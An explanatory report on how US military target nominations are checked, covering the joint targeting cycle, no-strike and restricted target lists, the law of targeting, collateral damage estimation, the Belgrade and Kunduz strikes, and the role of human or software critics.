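# Checks on military target nominations: no-strike lists, collateral damage estimates, legal review and AI critics

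## How a target is proposed and approved, and what a critic is

Before the US military carries out a planned strike, analysts, staff officers and military lawyers look for reasons not to attack the proposed target. They search registers of protected sites such as hospitals and schools, estimate the likely harm to nearby civilians, and assess whether the attack would be lawful. Several allies use parts of the American method. The checks have drawn wide attention since February 28, 2026, when missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed at least 165 people. According to Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis of the strike, a preliminary US military inquiry found American forces likely responsible and traced the error to an intelligence record that still listed the school as part of a neighbouring naval base.

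In most of these checks, one person proposes a target and other people object. Some systems now propose or rank targets and leave the objections to people. A program could also do the reverse and look for faults in an analyst's proposal. Judging either arrangement requires knowing what the existing checks examine, and in what order.

### What a target package contains

The main public source on the American process is the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the doctrine for targeting in joint operations. Commanders must follow it unless they judge that exceptional circumstances require otherwise. The doctrine defines a target as any facility, person, piece of equipment, organisation or virtual entity that performs a function for the adversary and that a commander might act against.

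A target nomination is a formal proposal to attack one particular object or person. The file behind it, called the target package, has to establish what the target is, where it is, what evidence supports both claims, why an attack would help and what the attack would do. US forces keep the package as an electronic target folder, a set of linked web pages that holds intelligence, planning and legal information under the target's identification number. Popular Science's *The Pentagon won't say why its targeting manual was released online* describes the folder as the document that shows that a building is an insurgent group's weapons cache and not a general store full of civilians. Commanders who select targets also have to answer set questions, such as how the adversary would react to losing the target.

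Analysts build the folder in three stages (basic, intermediate and advanced). Each stage has its own minimum of data, and the last brings the folder to the detail that a strike needs. Sensors can record a building's location, size and shape, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff warn that what people use it for is often difficult to discern, because analysts have to infer this from known facts. For example, a photograph of a long shed beside a paved yard fits a tank workshop, a bus garage and a furniture factory about equally well.

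Much of the information in a folder comes from a target database, which holds the official intelligence records of sites. In 2016 the American database was the Modernized Integrated Database, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Target Development Standards* (2016) set out who could change it. In the controlled part of the database, only accounts with the code of the responsible producer, the organisation that answers for that subject, could create, update or delete a record. Other organisations with a producer code could submit a change request for the responsible producer to review. The rule protects the data from careless edits, but an analyst building a folder may be working from a record that another organisation owns and be unable to correct it directly.

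In a fictional case, an analyst nominates a military vehicle depot. The depot's database record is eight years old and shows every building inside the perimeter fence as part of the site. Army mechanics still repair trucks there. But a clinic stands 90 metres away, and one building inside the old fence is now a vocational college, a change that is not in the record.

### The six phases

US doctrine describes targeting as a cycle of six phases, some of which staff may run at the same time.

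In phase 1, the joint force commander, the officer in charge of all the services' forces in an operation, sets objectives, priorities and limits, and decides who else may validate targets and approve the final list. Under this scheme, a target is worth attacking only if doing so serves an objective. For the depot, that objective might be slowing the movement of enemy ground forces.

Most of the checking happens in phase 2, target development, which is also where Just Security places the likely failure at Minab. Analysts start from a whole system, here the enemy army's supply and repair network, and work down to single sites. They ask how much the system relies on the depot and how fast the army could repair its trucks somewhere else. Then someone enters the depot as a potential target. Doctrine calls this entry a "nomination" and uses the same word for a second step the depot needs later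 in the phase, when a commander puts forward the approved target for attack in a particular period.

Vetting and validation come between the two nominations. In vetting, the intelligence agencies review whether the intelligence behind a nomination is accurate. According to the Joint Staff's briefing *Joint Targeting Cycle and Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology (CDM)* (2009), which the American Civil Liberties Union has published, the agencies look at a target's identification, location, function and significance, at civilian objects of concern, and at what intelligence the United States would gain or lose by striking. In the briefing, the agencies also vote and give advice on each target.

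The 2018 doctrine is narrower and makes vetting optional. The commander initiates it for targets that have a high risk of being mischaracterised, or that may have a civilian use as well as a military one. The Joint Chiefs of Staff reason that if the agencies had to vet everything, they would spend too little time on the risky targets. The agencies' answers are meant to make the risk and uncertainty clear, and they do not bind the commander. The same publication elsewhere describes validation as a step for candidates that have already passed vetting, which leaves some doubt about how routine vetting is. If vetting is optional, the depot might never be vetted, because a commander who requests it only for doubtful targets has to notice the doubt first, and a tidy record of an ordinary depot gives little reason for any.

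In validation, a target validation board or similar body reviews whether attacking the target would serve the commander's aims and comply with the law and the rules of engagement, the orders that set out when and how forces may use force. If the depot passes, staff enter it on the joint target list, or on the restricted target list if forces may attack it only under stated limits. Because the two reviews cover different questions, a validation board can correctly conclude that destroying a vehicle depot would serve the commander's aims when nobody has asked whether the whole site is still a vehicle depot.

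The no-strike list is a register of objects that forces may not attack, such as hospitals, schools and embassies, unless someone formally changes their status. Doctrine covers it alongside the target lists in phase 2, but planners also check it when they choose weapons and before an attack on any target that appears at short notice.

Legal review has no fixed place either. The commander's lawyer, the staff judge advocate, advises on targeting recommendations and decisions, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff note that international law may affect every phase. The 2009 briefing placed a combined "effects and legal review" after the review of the intelligence, but the only question beside it on the slide is whether the strike would further the commander's objectives. The briefing covers compliance with the law of war under validation instead.

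Once the depot is on a list, the air, land or maritime commander under the joint force commander can nominate it for a set period, typically the one covered by a single air tasking order (the schedule of air missions). Staff merge these nominations into a single draft list in order of priority. There are often more targets than the available aircraft and munitions can strike, so staff draw a cut line where resources will probably run out.

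In phase 3, capabilities analysis, planners work out how to attack. They identify what part of the target is vulnerable, match weapons to it, discard infeasible options and estimate the effects of the rest. In this phase, trained and certified staff also carry out collateral damage estimation (CDE), the step-by-step method for estimating the harm a planned strike would do to civilians and civilian objects nearby, for every weapon the planners have proposed against the target. CDE is meant to identify objects like the clinic. The college is a harder case because on paper it is part of the target rather than near it. Where the expected harm exceeds set criteria, the decision goes up to the Secretary of Defense or the President.

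In phase 4, the commander approves the draft list, rejects it or approves it with changes. By then, targeting staff have reduced each long folder to a short brief, and the joint force commander normally hears a summary of the resulting plan. A caveat about the date of a record reaches the commander only if both the brief and the summary include it.

Phase 5 covers detailed planning by the units and the attack itself. Staff are supposed to check again that the target still contributes to the objectives and that they have its location right. The one other formal prompt to reopen old evidence is the Joint Chiefs of Staff's advice that the intelligence agencies get a chance to raise their concerns again before the decision, especially if considerable time has passed since validation. This matters for fixed sites because regional commands keep target folders for contingency plans in peacetime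 and may not use them for years. In phase 6, analysts assess the damage, including damage to civilians, and recommend whether to strike again.

### Targets that appear during operations

The sequence above describes deliberate targeting, which deals with targets that planners know about and have scheduled or hold ready. Dynamic targeting deals with targets of opportunity, usually within the current 24 hours of operations. These are either known sites that staff had not selected for the current cycle or unexpected targets, such as a missile launcher that drives out of a tunnel.

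In dynamic targeting, crews and staff work through six quick steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Fixing a target means confirming its identity and position. Most of the checks happen in the fourth step, when staff validate the target, consult the no-strike and restricted lists, apply the rules of engagement, estimate collateral damage and obtain a decision. The Joint Chiefs of Staff apply the same general standards of diligence to dynamic targeting but accept that the file may be less detailed. They count a target as fully developed once the intelligence is sufficient to meet the operational and legal requirements. When one aircraft carries both the sensors and the weapons, its crew may find and fix a target almost at once and complete the remaining steps with much shorter coordination and approval.

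The shortened process depends on positive identification, which the Joint Staff defined in 2009 as reasonable certainty that the object of attack is a legitimate military target. A Just Security article by writers with military experience, on how the United States and its allies limit civilian harm, gives examples of what this can require. If no one on the ground can see the target, the rules of engagement may demand two kinds of evidence, for example a phone intercept and earlier intelligence that an enemy meeting would take place in the building. If a drone loses sight of an enemy fighter, its crew must identify the person again before anyone may fire. When ground troops are under attack and there is no time for a full CDE, a pilot or a controller on the ground makes a rough one. The article concedes that civilians are always at greatest risk when there is least time to deliberate.

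The depot is a fixed site, so this haste is unnecessary. Its staff could have ordered a new photograph at almost any point in eight years, which directly affects their legal obligations.

### The legal rules behind the checks

Most of the modern law of targeting is in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States has never become a party to it. *On Target* (Schmitt and Widmar, 2014) counted 173 parties among 193 states and listed the United States and Israel as non-parties. Both still regard nearly all of the protocol's targeting provisions as customary law, meaning rules that bind every state because states follow them out of a sense of legal obligation. American military lawyers therefore work with largely the same rules as their allies, but as customary law rather than treaty law.

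**Distinction** requires the parties to a conflict to tell civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military ones, and to direct their operations only against combatants and military objectives (Article 48). Under Article 52(2), an object is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action by its nature, location, purpose or use, and its destruction or capture offers a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". Both conditions must hold at the time of the attack. The Joint Chiefs of Staff give the example of a school, which becomes a military objective when enemy troops occupy it and may cease to be one when they leave. They accept the test but read its first condition broadly, to include objects that sustain the enemy's war effort, which the treaty text does not mention. The depot's workshops qualify on any reading. The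 college qualifies only if the army is using it now, regardless of what the building was eight years ago.

Lawyers differ over whether an honest mistake breaks this rule. As Just Security explains, the obligation is objective, in that the target must actually be a military objective. The United States adds a good-faith qualifier, under which an attack complies if the attacker sincerely and reasonably believed the target was a military objective. Whether that belief was reasonable depends a good deal on the checks that supported it.

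**Proportionality** forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The United States accepts this rule as customary law, and the wording in its doctrine is close to the treaty's. The test is what the attacker knew or should have known before the attack about the likely harm. The eventual death toll matters only as evidence of whether the forecast was reasonable. The military writers in Just Security call the judgment highly subjective because civilian harm and military advantage have no common unit. They think the rule on precautions protects civilians better in practice.

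Article 57 covers **precautions in attack**. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is not civilian, take feasible precautions in choosing weapons and methods to limit civilian harm, and refrain from attacking if that harm would be excessive. Forces must take constant care to spare civilians throughout the operation. They must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes clear that the target is not a lawful military objective, and they must warn civilians where circumstances permit. The United States also accepts these duties as customary law, and the Law of War Manual, the Defense Department's legal guide for the forces, places them under the principle of humanity.

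What is "feasible" depends on the time, aircraft and information that a commander actually has. Checking the depot with a drone is not feasible if other troops need the drone more urgently. But more checking is feasible for a fixed site that planners have known about for years, and Just Security argues that the standard requires at least reasonably current data. An analyst with a week to spare and access to recent satellite images would struggle to defend an eight-year-old record under that standard.

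Under the **presumption of civilian status** in Article 52(3), if it is doubtful whether an object that normally serves civilian purposes, such as a school or a house, is contributing to military action, the attacker must presume that it is not. The United States long disagreed, officially holding that no such presumption was legally required or operationally advisable. Articles of War's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023) treats the July 31, 2023 update to the Law of War Manual as a reversal of that view. Just Security's *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual*, which carried the announcement, lists two changes: a revised section on assessing information before an attack and a new section on feasible precautions to verify targets.

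*DoD's law of war about-face is problematic for both civilians and warfighters* (2023) calls the reversal a well-meant mistake that could endanger both civilians and warfighters. Voss (2023), in *The Limited Impact of Changes to the Defense Department's Law of War Manual*, finds the legal changes significant but thinks they leave confusion about how to implement them.

The American wording also differs from the treaty's. Article 52(3) applies when there is doubt about an object that is normally civilian. The manual presumes that all persons and objects are civilian "unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives". This presumption is broader, but it may protect less, because an old database entry is available information. The entry for the depot indicates that every building inside the fence is military. Under a literal reading of the manual, that entry could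 defeat the presumption for the college before anyone had a doubt. Protection would then depend on the duty to verify, which is perhaps why the update revised both rules together.

### Critics and recommenders

A critic is a person or system that examines an answer someone else has already proposed and reports problems with it. The people who carry out vetting, validation and legal review are critics in this sense. A target-finding program is a recommender, which proposes an answer for someone else to accept or reject.

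The contrast goes back to a medical program of the early 1980s. Perry Miller, of the anesthesiology department at Yale, built a system that critiqued a physician's plan for anesthetising a patient. Miller (1983), in *ATTENDING*, contrasted this with other medical decision systems, which in effect tried to tell the physician what to do. He expected doctors to accept a critic more readily, and he saw social, medical and legal advantages in leaving the plan with them. These were his hopes for a program then in experimental use for teaching residents. Miller (1983), in *Medical Plan-Analysis*, described the core of the method as identifying, assessing and discussing a plan's risks and the trade-offs between them.

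A later medical project suggests that the difference between a recommender and a critic lies less in the software than in how people use it. TraumAID was a program that produced its own treatment plans for injured patients, and its developers had to decide how it should communicate them to physicians. *Critiquing*, a thesis on the project, proposed that physicians first tell the system what they intended to do, and that the system respond to those intentions. The same planning engine could thus serve as recommender or critic. The thesis also required critiques to be fast and short but give enough reason to convince, demands that a targeting officer would recognise.

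Four questions help to tell the two roles apart in any particular arrangement, and to tell a useful critic from an idle one.

The first is whether the analyst or the program proposes the target. If the analyst commits to the depot before the program responds, the program is a critic. If the program proposes the depot, it is recommending and the analyst is the critic, whatever their job title. The people who review a machine nomination, a target that software has proposed or ranked, are therefore critics. In practice a critic can also start to recommend. A program that reports "the clinic is too close" is only criticising, but if it adds "use a smaller weapon from the north", it has begun to recommend, and someone ought to check that advice too.

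A check also depends on what information the checker has that the proposer lacked. A reviewer who opens the same eight-year-old record as the analyst will also find a depot there, and will agree. Last month's satellite image, a register of schools or a phone call to an aid organisation could each reveal the college. Agencies that vet a target may have their own sources, which is their main advantage over a second reading of the folder.

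Checkers also differ in what they may do. A checker may flag a problem without changing who makes the decision, as the agencies do in vetting. It may set a condition, such as requiring that an analyst look at a new image before anyone strikes the depot, or that forces attack only at night, when the college is empty. Or it may veto the strike. An entry on the no-strike list works roughly as a veto until someone with the authority removes it, and a validation board vetoes a target when it refuses to put it on a list. A veto stops more bad strikes than a flag does, but it also stops good ones when the checker is wrong, so commanders have reason to limit its use.

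The last question is who must answer the critic. Miller's program addressed its critique to the physician who had written the plan and could change it. A flag on the depot could go to the analyst, the lawyer or the commander, who would each use it differently. The analyst can order a new image but has already put his or her name to the nomination, while the commander can stop the strike but hears only a summary. Under American doctrine, commanders should consider the intelligence agencies' concerns before they decide. The doctrine does not require a reply, so a commander can read a warning about the depot's record and approve the strike without leaving an explanation.

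## No-strike and restricted target lists

The no-strike list is one of the strongest checks in the American process, because forces may not attack a listed object until a senior commander changes its status. The Joint Staff sets out the procedure in an instruction to all the services, which it revises every few years. One public edition is the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2009). A 2012 edition replaced it, and a 2015 edition followed. Later documents cite a 2021 edition, so the current rules may differ in detail from those in the earlier editions.

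### What each list holds

The military calls an object that belongs on the no-strike list a no-strike entity. In both editions, an object qualifies if attacking it might violate international law or an agreement, or might damage relations with coalition partners and local people. A command can therefore list a site for political reasons even where the law would permit an attack.

The restricted target list, by contrast, holds valid military targets that a commander wants to shield from certain kinds of attack, whether for political, environmental or operational reasons or to limit civilian harm. An intelligence agency that is listening to an enemy headquarters might also want the building left standing. Each entry gives the limit, the command that asked for it, the reason and the officer who can approve an attack. The depot could go on this list if the commander barred large bombs so close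 to the clinic. The clinic itself belongs on the no-strike list, which commands must keep separate.

The 2015 edition sorts protected sites into two categories by sensitivity. Category I has ten groups, which include embassies, places of worship, museums, schools, civilian and military hospitals, refugee camps, prisons, aid organisations' property, and dams whose destruction could flood civilian areas. Category II covers housing, meeting places such as stadiums and markets, public utilities and food stores. Each type of site has a five-digit category code in the target database. The clinic near the depot would have the code 43420, and the vocational college would have 49630, the code for nonmilitary technical and trade schools.

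A site can have legal protection without being on a no-strike list. An ordinary house, for example, is protected under the law of war whether or not it is listed. Category I sites usually form the core of a list, but a command may leave one off if it also serves a military purpose. Category II sites may or may not be listed.

The 2009 edition classifies buildings of unknown purpose as Category II protected objects, but the category tables in the 2015 edition omit this rule. The 2015 edition does tell analysts to consider every building in a collateral damage analysis unless it is clearly uninhabitable. Both editions tell them to assume that a no-strike entity on a military base still has its protected function unless someone confirms otherwise. Neither instruction fully replaces the 2009 rule, which protected buildings because their purpose was unknown.

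### How an object gets onto the no-strike list

Each regional command, such as the one responsible for the Middle East, keeps no-strike lists for countries in its area, and its commander approves them. Staff draft a list by searching the target database for every record with one of the core category codes. There were 13 groups of these codes in 2009 and 14 in 2015.

In 2009 the Joint Chiefs of Staff encouraged commands to automate this step. If the responsible officer approved the codes and the automated process, the list counted as approved and changed whenever the database did. No one has to look at the entries, and the search misses any school whose record has the wrong code.

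People then add protected sites missing from the database. Intelligence agencies, the services, allied forces and civilian departments such as the State Department are supposed to report any they know about. A good report gives the site's name, coordinates and outline, and if possible the number of people there and their working hours. In 2009 the Joint Chiefs of Staff noted that a street address does little to define a site. The Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence arm, oversees the organisations that approve nominations and check their codes. Verification takes time, so a command may add an unverified site at once if it is at risk.

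The search for protected sites is uneven. Both editions direct analysts to look first around objects already on the target lists. Where there are no target lists and nobody has marked out areas of interest, analysts start with the national capital and work down through six classes of city, ending with places of fewer than 20,000 people. The 2009 edition also warns that commands listing sites in lower-priority countries cannot count on the same level of detail in the database.

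Old entries may get little further attention. In 2009 commands had to update their lists at least once a year. The 2015 edition calls for "frequent and routine reviews" but lets the commands decide when to update. Under both editions, reviewers may check only additions and deletions, because someone has already verified the original entries. This is more reasonable for a cathedral than for a clinic, which can move, close or open a second building. In 2015 the Joint Chiefs of Staff set an age limit for the imagery behind a collateral damage estimate, but a footnote says the limit does not imply any standard for refreshing the databases.

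### Comparing a nomination with the list

In the 2015 edition, each entry must include at least an identification number, a category code, a name, coordinates and the method that produced the coordinates. If a nominated target has the same number and code as an entry, the target is itself a listed object. Staff can also display the list as a layer on a digital map, which shows any listed site at or near the point they plan to hit. The map's accuracy depends on the coordinates, and those taken from imagery with a resolution of five metres or coarser, for example, are not accurate enough for the automated tools.

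Whenever the no-strike list, the restricted list or the joint target list changes, the command must compare it with the other two. Staff must also check every target against the latest no-strike list before an attack.

If the listed object in a match is the target itself, staff normally cannot proceed unless its status changes. If the object is near the target, the attack may still go ahead, subject to a collateral damage estimate and the commander's judgment of proportionality.

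A protected building inside a military base, such as a school, needs more care. The base goes on the target list and the building on the no-strike list, each with its own category code, but the two may share one identification number. An analyst who compares only the numbers might therefore confuse the school with the base. A separate record for the school prevents this, but only if somebody has noticed the school and created the record.

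### How an object loses protection

When enemy use has made a no-strike entity a lawful target, analysts following the 2015 edition keep the original database record and create a second one with a "hostile" category code. The command moves the site from the no-strike list to the joint or restricted target list and records the time and reason. Only the regional commander or a designated representative may make this change, unless higher authority decides otherwise.

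The military calls a site dual-use if it serves both soldiers and civilians, such as a power station that supplies an army base and a city. Such a site gets a remark in the database instead of the hostile code, and the remark gives the command the option of striking it. Civilians inside still count as civilians in the casualty estimate.

Forces may attack a site without first moving it between lists if troops are taking fire from it, or if intelligence confirms its military use and the need to strike is urgent. The Secretary of Defense can narrow these exceptions through the rules of engagement.

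In the 2009 edition, the Joint Chiefs of Staff wrote that no-strike entities lose their protection "provided the adversary has been put on notice", and they applied this condition to places of worship as well as hospitals. The 2015 edition drops the condition from the general rule. A footnote keeps it for hospitals and quotes the First Geneva Convention, under which protection may cease only after a warning has gone unheeded. The 2015 edition gives the example of a school where the enemy stores weapons, without mentioning a warning.

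It is less clear how a site regains its protection. The 2015 edition recommends periodic reviews of the intelligence but does not require them. If there is no sign after 12 months that the site has returned to its original function, commands should have its civilian record removed from the database, leaving only the military one. Analysts are supposed to keep the removed entry under review. If soldiers occupy a school for 13 months and then leave, pupils may return to a building that the database lists as purely military, and their safety would depend on an analyst noticing the change.

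### What an empty search means

A match is a good reason to stop, because it means someone identified the site as protected. But a search may find nothing either because the target is not protected or because it is a protected site that nobody entered, or that someone entered with the wrong code or in the wrong place.

When a search of the no-strike list finds no match, the reassurance it gives depends on how completely the list covers the buildings that analysts are likely to mistake for military ones. Suppose 10 of 1,000 nominated buildings are really schools or clinics. If the list includes nine of them, the check removes those nine and leaves one protected building among the remaining 991. The chance that a remaining target is a school or clinic has then fallen from 1% to about 0.1%.

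Now suppose that analysts nominated those 10 buildings because the target database wrongly shows them as military. The no-strike list comes largely from searches of the same database, and a search for school codes does not return a building with a barracks code. Outside reports might still have put one of the 10 on the list, but the other nine would pass, and the risk for each remaining target would hardly have changed. A list can include nearly every school in a country and still miss most of the schools in danger of attack, because the same mistake gets a school nominated and keeps it off the list. This is a common-cause failure, in which several checks fail together because they depend on the same faulty input.

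Regular updating helps, and the United Nations humanitarian office has recommended it in a 2017 compilation of military practice. Bagshaw, in *Reducing the humanitarian impact of the use of explosive weapons*, pairs it with a precaution that does not depend on any list. Wherever there is evidence of human habitation, forces should presume that civilians are present until it becomes apparent that they are not. If forces cannot assess the risk, they should not fire. Under this rule, a site's absence from a no-strike list would not be enough to show that no civilians are there.

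### Belgrade, 1999

On May 7, 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. The attack killed three Chinese journalists. The Los Angeles Times (1999) reported that China at first rejected the American explanations and apologies.

The intended target was the headquarters of the Federal Directorate for Supply and Procurement, a Yugoslav agency that supported the war effort. The CIA usually advised on kinds of target and left individual nominations to others, but it had proposed this one and assembled the whole package itself. George Tenet, the agency's director, told Congress that July that officers had the directorate's street address and needed coordinates (*DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing*, 1999). None of the three maps they used showed the directorate, so one officer estimated its position with land-navigation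 methods that give only approximate locations. The building the officer picked, about 300 metres from the right one, was the Chinese embassy, which had moved to that part of the city in 1996.

Staff ran the coordinates through several databases to check for embassies or similar buildings nearby, and found none. Every database that included the embassy still placed it at its old address, some four miles away. American officials had visited the new building several times, and an intelligence report from 1997 gave the correct address, but nobody had entered that address in the databases. Tenet told Congress that the databases were built "to catalog targets not non-targets" and that diplomatic buildings got little attention for that reason.

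The other reviews did not make up for this. CIA officials discussed the nomination at three meetings, and no one questioned how the officer had found the location. Reviewers at the military's European headquarters and in the Joint Staff saw no caution in the package and assumed that the location was right. They checked the coordinates on the target sheet against those an analyst had entered in the database for the same nomination, a procedure that Tenet called circular.

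A rule like the 2009 one on buildings of unknown purpose protects only buildings that the analyst admits to not knowing, so it would not have covered the Chinese embassy. According to the Department of Defense's *May 10 Background Briefing on China Embassy Bombing*, given three days after the attack, the 1997 map showed an unidentified building at the target location. But by the time anyone searched for protected sites, the target package listed the building as the directorate's headquarters.

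One intelligence officer did doubt the nomination, which he had learned of by chance. He remembered that the directorate was a block away from the marked position, though even he did not suspect that the building there was an embassy. He telephoned the task force in Naples three days before the bombing and again on the day of the attack, when the aircraft was already on its way. The people he spoke to on the second call thought he meant that the building was still a legitimate target belonging to the directorate.

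Tenet said that a correct entry for the embassy would have exposed the error, which seems right. The main strength of a list is that comparing a target's position with the listed positions can uncover a mistaken identity even when nobody suspects one. The officer who made the calls became suspicious only because of a memory from years earlier.

At the same hearing, Deputy Secretary of Defense John Hamre judged the no-strike system sound in concept but inadequate in practice, because it depended on databases that people did not keep up to date (Hamre, 1999, *Inadvertent Bombing of the Chinese Embassy in Belgrade, Yugoslavia, May 7, 1999*). He also defended the wider process. Forces had attacked over 900 targets, and he knew of only one that planners had located in the wrong building, so he put the success rate at 99.9%. However, investigators had not yet found the cause in 14 of the 30 cases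 of unintended damage. The figure is also weak evidence of the list's quality, because most of the 900 targets really were military and even a badly incomplete list would have passed them.

After the bombing, the agencies committed to reporting whenever a foreign embassy moved and to asking other governments where their buildings were. By 2009, analysts were to produce and check no-strike records for diplomatic sites first. These measures suit embassies, which are few and have governments that can report their locations. A school can open without any foreign ministry knowing, and the outdated record behind the Minab strike was for a school.

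### Kunduz, 2015

Early on October 3, 2015, an American AC-130 gunship attacked a hospital run by the aid organisation Médecins Sans Frontières in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people. The hospital was on the no-strike list, and the organisation had sent the hospital's coordinates to American forces days before.

US Central Command, which directs American forces in the region, released its investigation in April 2016. It found that the crew had taken off early to answer an emergency call and had not received the no-strike list. Afghan forces wanted an attack on an intelligence headquarters that the Taliban had seized. When the crew entered the building's coordinates, the aircraft's sensors pointed to an open field. The crew then looked for a building that fitted the description and chose the hospital, several hundred metres from the intended target.

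Shortly before firing, the crew sent the hospital's coordinates to their headquarters at Bagram air base. This was one more chance to use the no-strike list, which the staff there had, but nobody realised that the coordinates matched an entry. An equipment failure had cut off the aircraft's video and electronic messages, and the headquarters staff believed that troops on the ground needed immediate help. The attack lasted about half an hour, and hospital staff telephoned American officials while it continued.

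The written rule was adequate. The 2009 edition required staff to check every target that appeared during operations against the list, as did the 2015 edition, published two months after the attack. The exception for troops under fire applies only when the fire comes from the protected site, and the investigators found that the crew had seen no hostile activity at the hospital.

At Kunduz, the information existed but either did not reach the people who needed it or reached them in a form they did not recognise. The Joint Chiefs of Staff make commanders responsible for getting the list to every level of their commands, but a crew that leaves before its briefing misses it, and a crew that hears only coordinates over the radio may not recognise them as a hospital's. An automatic alarm would have needed only the list and the target's coordinates, and headquarters had both. In Belgrade the same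 alarm would not have sounded, because the embassy's coordinates were wrong in every database. Improving delivery of the list does not correct errors in it, so the two problems need separate repairs.

### Checking the depot

For the vehicle depot, the search works as intended on one building, a clinic, but fails on another. The clinic stands outside the fence and has its own record with a medical code. An analyst who opens the map layer sees it close to the workshops. The attack can still go ahead because the clinic is not the target, but the clinic is included in the collateral damage estimate, and the commander may restrict the weapons as a result.

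A check against the no-strike list finds no match for the college because the database shows its building as part of the depot, under the depot's identification number and military code. Only after someone discovers that it is a college do the rules for schools take effect. It should then have its own record, a school code and an entry on the no-strike list, and analysts should assume it is still a school unless someone confirms otherwise.

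If a college near a depot is missing from the no-strike list, someone might still notice the omission. Once the depot is on the target list, analysts are supposed to give priority to finding protected sites around it. An ally, a diplomat or the college itself could send in the coordinates, and a program could search for unlisted sites without waiting for anyone to report them.

### A list as a critic

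A no-strike list has great authority as a check on target nominations, and an officer who overrules it must normally record the reason. Searching it takes no judgment, so the check is quick and its result is hard to dispute. But the list shows only that someone once recorded a protected site at a certain place. It contains nothing about the evidence in a target package, so it cannot show that an intercept is ambiguous or that a source is out of date.

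The people who add sites to a no-strike list are, in effect, the critics of a nomination. Médecins Sans Frontières objected in advance to an attack on its hospital by sending the coordinates, and the list was meant to get that objection to whoever was about to fire. An empty search may mean only that nobody has reported the site, so it should not count in favour of a nomination, and a careful analyst would want to know how recently anyone had looked. Under the 2015 edition, a list must include the method used to produce the coordinates, but not the date when anyone last checked the site.

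## Collateral damage estimation

Trained staff use collateral damage estimation (CDE) to work out how many people an attack would hurt near its target, for example in a clinic 90 metres from a vehicle depot. The same instruction contains the rules for CDE and for no-strike lists. Its 2015 edition covers the whole CDE method, although the Pentagon has since dropped an important part, a numerical limit on expected casualties.

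The Joint Chiefs of Staff describe the method as a balance of probability, statistical analysis and "operational art". They base its figures on weapons tests, combat observations and computer models, and intend it to err on the side of caution. They warn analysts and commanders not to treat the results as exact.

### Five questions

Staff must answer five questions before they engage any target. Put simply, the Joint Chiefs of Staff ask:

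1. Has someone positively identified the target?
2. Are there civilians, protected objects or hazards such as toxic chemicals within range of the planned weapon's effects?
3. Would a different weapon or method of attack reduce the harm and still accomplish the mission?
4. If not, how many civilian casualties will the attack probably cause?
5. Is that harm excessive in relation to the expected military advantage, and must a higher commander take the decision?

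Identifying the target is mainly the job of people other than the analyst who prepares the estimate, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff reworded the first question in 2015 to make this clear. The analyst confirms that someone else has identified the target, and stops if nobody has. The rest of the estimate assumes that the identification is right, yet in a footnote to the same question, the Joint Chiefs of Staff report that most incidents of collateral damage result from misidentified targets.

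### Five levels

Analysts use a collateral effects radius, the distance beyond which a weapon's risk to civilians falls below an accepted level. The radius allows for errors in the weapon's aim and in the target's recorded position. Analysts measure it outward from the aim point, or from the outline of the whole target, to mark a hazard area. If that area contains no civilian objects, the estimate is "low" and the analysis can end. Otherwise the estimate is "high" and analysts move to the next level, where narrower assumptions about the attack usually shrink the hazard area.

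| Level | What the analyst assumes | What a low estimate permits |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Initial analysis | The widest effects of any conventional weapon in the US inventory | Almost any conventional weapon |
| 2. General analysis | The widest effects of any guided weapon | Guided weapons only |
| 3. Weaponeering analysis | One particular weapon | That weapon, used as the analyst assumed |
| 4. Refined analysis | One particular weapon, usually going off inside the target or underground, with civilians sheltering in buildings | That weapon, used in that way |
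| 5. Casualty analysis | A number of people in each affected building | An attack whose expected casualties are within the limit, if necessary only at certain times |

The Joint Chiefs of Staff call level 1 the most important and complex step, because all the other levels rely on information from it. The analyst confirms the target's identification, draws its outline, works out what each part of the site does and checks that the rules of engagement permit the attack. The analyst then finds out whether the site also serves civilians, marks the hazard area and searches it for civilian objects, and considers whether the attack could release toxic material or do lasting damage to health or the environment.

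The search normally relies on aerial or satellite images, which should be no more than 90 days old. The commander may accept images up to 180 days old if intelligence shows no sign of change around the target. An analyst who has nothing newer than 90 days must tell the commander about the added risk.

A low estimate still leaves some risk. At the first three levels, the accepted risk is a less than 10% chance that an unprotected person standing on open ground in a summer uniform would be seriously wounded. This figure is per person, so a crowd just outside the hazard area would face a larger total risk. At level 4, the analyst assumes that civilians are indoors and instead accepts less than 1% structural damage to buildings from the blast. The Joint Chiefs of Staff concede that nobody has characterised the effects of blast debris, although troops have observed that it is a significant hazard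 to civilians.

Because the analysis ends at the first low estimate, staff can save their time for difficult cases. But this also makes overestimates more likely to be caught than underestimates. If an analyst mistakes a ruined shed for a house, the estimate comes out high, and someone will look at the building again at the next level. If the analyst overlooks a house, the estimate may come out low at level 1. The analysis then ends with the fewest restrictions on the attack, and nobody checks for the house at a later step.

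### Counting the people

Analysts estimate casualties when the collateral damage assessment is high at each of the first four levels. Some targets go to level 5 automatically, including dual-use sites and places where the enemy is using civilians as shields against their will. A target that reaches level 5 stays classified there even if the casualty estimate is small.

Analysts use the type of building and the time of day to estimate how many people will be inside when a bomb hits, because nobody can count them in advance. The Joint Chiefs of Staff provide a form that lists more than 20 types of place, including village houses, schools, warehouses and stadiums. For each type, the regional command enters the number of people per 1,000 square feet by day, by night and during special events. Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US government research centre, produces the population data. The figures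 are meant to be standard maximums for each activity.

The calculation for each building is:

casualty estimate = (affected floor area in square feet ÷ 1,000) × people per 1,000 square feet × casualty factor

The casualty factor is the share of people in a place that analysts count as casualties. It is 1.0 for outdoor places and for buildings that reach into the inner half of the radius, and 0.25 for buildings that reach only the outer half. Analysts add up the results for all the buildings and round up to a whole number.

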